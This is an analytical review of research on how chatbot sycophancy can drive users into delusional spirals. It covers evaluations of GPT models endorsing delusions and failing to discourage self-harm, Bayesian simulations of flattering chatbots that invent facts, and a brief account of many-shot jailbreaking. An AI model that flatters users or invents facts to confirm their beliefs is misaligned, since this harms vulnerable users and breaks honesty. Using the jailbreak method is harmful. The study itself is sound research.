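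"Delusional behaviour" in this estimate covers four behaviours. Without extra history, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in only 1.2% of the relevant replies but used metaphysical themes in 41.1%. More metaphysical themes could therefore raise the overall figure considerably, with few additional endorsements of delusions.

The paper's most prominent example is self-harm, which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage in 30.0% of replies without extra history and 41.1% with 350 extra messages. But the first figure covers all the stretches on self-harm, and the second only those with at least 350 earlier messages available. As in any pooled curve, the long conversations might have been harder from the start. Moore and colleagues avoid this problem in a version that uses the same stretches at every length, but they provide it only for delusional behaviour and for discouraging violence.

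Other features of DelusionEval could hide or exaggerate an effect of history. The researchers preferred stretches that made sense without earlier context, where the added history probably matters less than usual. The judge also reads the preceding messages, so a longer history could change its verdict even if the reply stayed the same. Because all the added messages came from the delusional conversation, we can't tell from this test whether 350 messages on an unrelated topic, such as cooking, would have had the same effect.

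GPT-5.4's decline and GPT-5.2 Instant's improvement may be compatible. Nicholls and colleagues compared a long history with none, while Moore and colleagues lengthened stretches of conversation that usually already made the problem visible. The first messages might alert a model to a delusion, and the next few hundred might gradually weaken its response. The two experiments also used different models and measures, so testing this explanation would require running one model across a full range of history lengths.

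### Varying only the chatbot's earlier replies

None of these experiments on delusions keeps the user's messages fixed and changes only the chatbot's earlier replies. Nicholls and colleagues added or removed both sides of the conversation together, as did Moore and colleagues. The reporters who had other chatbots continue the Brooks conversation also left both sides in place.

The 30-day script comes fairly close to such an experiment, because the user's messages were the same for every model while the replies differed. But each set of replies came from a different model, so if Gemini 2.5 Pro was still naive on day 30 and Claude Opus 4.5 wasn't, the cause could be their earlier replies or their training. Giving Gemini Claude's replies as its own history would separate the two causes.

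Moore and colleagues tried to statistically separate the effect of conversation length from that of the chatbot's earlier replies. They adjusted for the share of those replies that already showed the behaviour, and concluded that length has an effect beyond that of the accumulated replies. But the adjustment doesn't account for the number of replies that showed it. If half of the chatbot's replies show the behaviour, a history of 20 messages contains about 5 examples and one of 420 contains about 105, but the regression treats the two as equal in this respect. The additional 100 examples could explain some or all of the apparent effect of length.

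Experiments on other behaviour suggest that the number of examples matters. In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills the context window with examples of a model doing something it would normally refuse. Nicholls and colleagues recount that the model becomes more likely to do it as the number of examples grows, following a predictable curve. But each example usually contains both a harmful request and a compliant answer, so adding examples changes both sides of the dialogue.

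The best-controlled evidence still comes from the experiments on long tasks and mathematics problems, which changed or removed only the model's own earlier answers. They support the idea that a model's later outputs depend on its earlier ones, but they studied errors that the model could check, and the conversations had no insistent user.

Context can also change what a model says without any earlier mistake or persuasion. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), whose title states its finding, compares a model's answers and choices of action before and after it accumulates context. In one type of test, another agent tries to change the model's position, and in the other, the model only reads or does research. A change in the second type can't come from a user's insistence, but it could come from the reading material rather than the model's previous replies.

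Researchers can also intervene during a simulated conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) adjusted the chatbot's replies based on a score of how delusional the user's current language was, which substantially weakened the delusional dynamics of the conversation. This suggests that the replies influence what follows. But the adjustment continued throughout, so each reply might have been better because of the latest adjustment rather than because earlier replies were better.

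Liu, Zheng and colleagues test for a self-sustaining loop more directly in *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. Nine simulated users each have three 12-turn conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot receives a safety instruction once in the first conversation, the researchers steer it back to reality at intervals in the second, and they don't intervene in the third. If the single instruction worked at first but then wore off, something in the conversation would have to be rebuilding the unsafe behaviour. However, the researchers score whole conversations, so their scores can't show when an instruction wears off.

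Swapping the replies in conversations about delusions would need little new material. Moore and colleagues have published their code and offer the anonymised 20-message stretches under a data use agreement. GPT-5.4 has already written replies to the user messages in these stretches, and almost none of its replies endorse the delusion. Researchers could replace the original replies with those and have GPT-4o write the final reply to both versions.

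There are 50 stretches of conversation for testing endorsement. If GPT-4o wrote only one reply to each version of a stretch, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly 20 percentage points between versions, so it would have to write many replies to each.

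## Simulations of a user and a flattering chatbot

A simulation can isolate a loop that runs through the user by giving the chatbot no record of its own replies and letting only the user change. Swapping a chatbot's earlier replies can't detect such a loop. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of this kind in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* to test whether sycophancy can make even a rational person certain of something false.

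### A rational user and a chatbot that flatters her

The conversation is about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are dangerous. In the simulated world they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two new facts, which could be that day's headlines. Each fact points to the true answer with 60% probability and to the false answer with 40% probability.
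3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it is impartial, so it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

This user is rational but naive, since she assumes that the chatbot is always impartial. Suppose she starts at 50%, says she has doubts about the flu shot, and hears of a child's severe reaction to it. She knows that a report like this has a 60% chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. Her new belief that they are dangerous is therefore

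$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6.$$

Every report of danger multiplies her odds by 1.5, and every report of safety divides them by 1.5. A second report of danger would raise her confidence to 69%. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is more than 99% certain.

Her next message completes the loop. At 60%, she is more likely than before to say that vaccines are dangerous, so a sycophantic chatbot is more likely to send another alarming report. The chatbot only supports whatever she said last, without aiming to persuade her of anything.

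### How often she ends up certain of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer at any point. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate rose with $\pi$ and was significantly above the impartial rate even at $\pi = 0.1$. It reached 50% at $\pi = 1$, because the chatbot's reports carried no information about the world and the user was as likely to reach one extreme as the other.

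The rules are simple enough to calculate some other rates by hand. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 0.8% of users ever reach 99% confidence in the falsehood, compared with about 30% at $\pi = 0.5$. That value is realistic for some chatbots, since Chandra and colleagues cite measurements of 50% to 70% for leading models in 2025.

To separate the effect of flattery from the effect of false information, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that invents facts at random, whatever the user says. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot at every value of $\pi$ above zero. When all its reports are random, a little under a quarter of users reach 99% confidence in the falsehood at some point. They reach it by chance, and nothing in the conversation keeps them that confident.

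Chandra and colleagues then tested a remedy by restricting the sycophantic chatbot to true facts, though it could still choose which of the two to mention. Spirals became rarer, but their rate still rose with $\pi$ and was again significantly above the impartial chatbot's rate at $\pi = 0.1$. At $\pi = 0.5$, the calculated rate is at most 6%, compared with 30% for the chatbot that can invent facts. They conclude that the restriction reduces spirals but does not eliminate them, because selected truths can support a false belief.

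### When a false belief feeds itself

A spiral in these counts may be temporary, since the user only has to touch 99% once. Whether the belief sustains itself is a separate matter, and the model's rules settle it. If $p$ is the user's belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next reply supports it is

$$\pi p + 0.4\,(1-\pi)$$

for the sycophantic chatbot that can invent facts. When this is above one half, her false belief tends to grow, and when it is below one half, the belief tends to shrink. At $\pi = 0.8$ the turning point is a belief of 52.5%, so the slightest lean towards the falsehood tends to grow. At $\pi = 0.5$ it is 60%. If $\pi$ is below one sixth, even a user who is completely convinced tends to drift back towards the truth.

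The table gives this limit for each chatbot. The figures follow from the model's rules and are not in the paper.

| Chatbot talking to a naive user | Lowest $\pi$ at which near-certainty in the falsehood sustains itself |
|---|---|
| Impartial | Never sustains itself |
| Invents facts at random | Never sustains itself |
| Flatters and can invent facts | 17% |
| Flatters with true facts, two to choose from | 42% |
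| Flatters with true facts, ten to choose from | 17% |

The last row suggests that the simulation makes the restriction to true facts look more useful than it would be in practice. Chandra and colleagues gave the chatbot two facts per round for convenience. With ten, at least one would point to the false answer 99.4% of the time, so the chatbot would rarely need to invent one. A real chatbot that can search the web has far more than ten facts available.

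### A user who knows about flattery

The other remedy is to warn the user. She then knows exactly how the chatbot works except for the value of $\pi$, which she estimates along with the answer to the question. If the reports keep agreeing with whatever she has just said, she concludes that $\pi$ is high and gives them less weight.

Spirals became much rarer, but sycophancy still raised their rate significantly for $\pi$ between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate declined, because such heavy flattery is easy to detect. When an informed user talked to a sycophantic chatbot limited to true facts, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot from $\pi = 0.2$ upwards. This chatbot also caused more spirals in informed users than the one that invents facts. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selected truths leave fewer statistical traces.

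Bayes' rule limits how often the informed user can become confident in a falsehood. If someone starts at 50% and has a correct model of her source, the chance that she ever becomes 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to the average over all values of $\pi$, because she starts out considering them equally likely. The limit doesn't apply to the naive user, because her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. The large effects in this paper therefore come from misplaced trust. The effect on an ideal reasoner with the right model is small, but Chandra and colleagues point out that it could still matter for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

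The paper also notes that Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but kept spiralling. The simulation offers one explanation. Exhaustion or mania could also explain it, but the model includes neither.

### A loop that leaves no trace in the chatbot

In the four steps, the chatbot's next report depends only on the user's latest message, the new facts and chance. In the notation used earlier, $P(c_t = 1 \mid U_t, C_{t-1})$ is therefore the same whatever $C_{t-1}$ contains. The model has no dependence on prior outputs, but it still has a strong loop, because each reply changes the user's belief, and her belief determines her next message.

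**A loop can therefore run through the user alone, even if the chatbot's replies don't depend on its earlier ones.** Researchers who swapped this chatbot's earlier replies would find no effect on its later ones, even if it had misled many users.

Some tests of the other signatures could also easily miss the simulated loop. When $\pi = 1$, 50% of both first and hundredth replies in the pooled data support the falsehood, because half of the conversations move towards each extreme. The curve for length dependence is therefore flat, even though almost every conversation has changed completely. If only users who ended up deceived donate their logs, the curve from the same simulation rises from 74% to nearly 100%.

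The replies would cluster strongly within conversations, but the persistence comes from the user. If someone else took over mid-conversation, this chatbot would follow the new user's opinions from the first message. If instead the chatbot became impartial and the same user stayed, her false belief would outlast the change. Starting from 99% confidence, she would need about 60 honest replies on average to return to 50%.

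Evidence for this kind of loop has to come from the effect of the chatbot's replies on the user, which Mehta and colleagues estimated to be modest in the donated logs. Real chatbots also receive their own earlier replies as input, so both routes could operate in the same conversation. Chandra and colleagues left this second route out of their model, so they can use it to show that the route through the user is enough to produce a loop.

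### Two language models in conversation

Dohnány and colleagues simulated conversations using two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead of an equation for belief. One copy played an employee, and the other played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the employee wondering whether his coworkers had deliberately left him out of lunch, and continued for ten messages. They wrote instructions for five employees with different degrees of paranoia and six chatbots, which ranged from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive, and ran each of the 30 pairings ten times.

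Each party's state is its instructions plus the text of the conversation, rather than a probability, and it updates that state by writing the next message. A third copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. The researchers then tested whether one party's rating predicted the other's next rating, after controlling for the pairing, the position in the conversation and each party's own earlier ratings. It did in both directions, with coefficients of 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot.

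With these coefficients alone, a rise in paranoia fades over the exchange. If the employee's paranoia rises by one point, the chatbot's rises by 0.45, which adds only about 0.17 to the employee's next message. For the rise to keep growing, each party's paranoia must also carry over from its own previous message. If the carry-over is equal for both, it has to be above about 0.59. The study's finding of significant influence in both directions therefore doesn't by itself mean that belief will keep escalating.

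The study gives some evidence that language models pick up paranoia from each other. It is weaker evidence about people, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, because the "user" is also a language model. If GPT-4o-mini tends to match the tone of the text it receives, that tendency alone will look like influence in both directions. The design also can't separate the effect of the employee's messages on the chatbot from the effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies, because both were in its context.

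### A threshold, and an objection

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that Chandra and colleagues rely on heuristic arguments and case studies to explain how users move between sober and delusional states. The objection is partly fair. Chandra and colleagues define the simulation's rules exactly, but they report spiral rates without deriving the point at which a belief begins to sustain itself.

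Ghosh and colleagues offer an equation that has such a point built in. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the user's belief in the delusion, so that $x = 0$ means 50%. In the simplest case, where the user has no prior lean either way,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x - 2r \sinh x.$$

Without a chatbot, the term with $r$ pulls the user's belief back to 50%. The feedback gain $a$ pushes her belief further in whichever direction she already leans. It is the product of the chatbot's tendency to echo her and her susceptibility to flattery, so there is no loop if either is zero. Her belief returns to 50% when $a$ is below $2r$, but when $a$ is above $2r$, the 50% point becomes unstable and her belief settles on one side of it.

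With $r = 0.5$, the threshold is $a = 1$. At $a = 1.5$, the user settles at about 83% confidence that the delusion is true or about 83% confidence that it is false. If she believes the delusion, increasingly strong and steady outside evidence against it gradually lowers her confidence to about 72%. With any stronger evidence, the delusional state disappears and she becomes confident that the delusion is false. Weak counter-evidence would therefore look useless even when slightly stronger evidence would change her mind. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, nothing pulls the user's confidence back toward 50%, so it can rise to certainty.

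This equation is as much an assumption as the rules it is meant to improve on. Ghosh and colleagues did not fit it to any conversation, and the values of $a$ and $r$ for a real user are unknown. The chatbot's feedback again depends on the user's current beliefs and not on its own earlier replies, so this is a second model in which the loop runs through the user alone.

### From a possible mechanism to the reported cases

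If flattery and Bayesian updating alone produce false certainty in a simulation, then they are sufficient to produce it, and we don't need to assume that the user was foolish or ill. But the simulation can't establish that this mechanism operated in a particular case, because other mechanisms might produce the same conversation.

At least one step in the simulated spiral also occurs in people, who are less likely to discover a rule when a chatbot gives them examples that fit their guess. In the rule-guessing experiment from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, 29.5% of the participants who received random examples of the rule found it, compared with 8.4% when the AI agent chose examples that fitted their guess and 5.9% with GPT-5.1 in its default state.

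The same paper contains a milder model of flattery, in which the chatbot draws examples from the world as it would be if the user's guess were correct, but doesn't always pick the most supportive one. Individual users still become certain, but the average belief across many users stays the same. In the vaccine example, a user at 60% would on average still be at 60% after the next reply, whereas the sycophant in Chandra and colleagues' model would move her to 61.5%. The amount of harm a simulation predicts depends on such details, which nobody has measured in delusional conversations.

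Two features of the model by Chandra and colleagues fit the reported cases badly. First, the simulated user treats every reply as new evidence. When ChatGPT assured Brooks for the fiftieth time that his discovery was real, a rational listener would have given the repetition almost no weight. Second, the simulated user remains open to evidence and recovers if the chatbot becomes honest. A delusion in the psychiatric sense is fixed, so the model is better at explaining how someone might come to a false belief than why they would keep it against all evidence.

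The user's initial belief matters even more. Chandra and colleagues began every conversation at 50%, and they report that a more sceptical start lowers the rate of spiralling. If the user initially gives the falsehood a 12% chance, she will usually voice the sceptical view, and a sycophant will support that instead. Even with $\pi = 1$, she ends up convinced of the falsehood in only about one conversation in 1,700. Few people start out believing there is a 50% chance that they have overturned mathematics or that they live in a simulation. Something else has to bring them near the tipping point first, such as an illness, a night without sleep, or a chatbot that proposes the idea itself, which the sycophant in this model never does.
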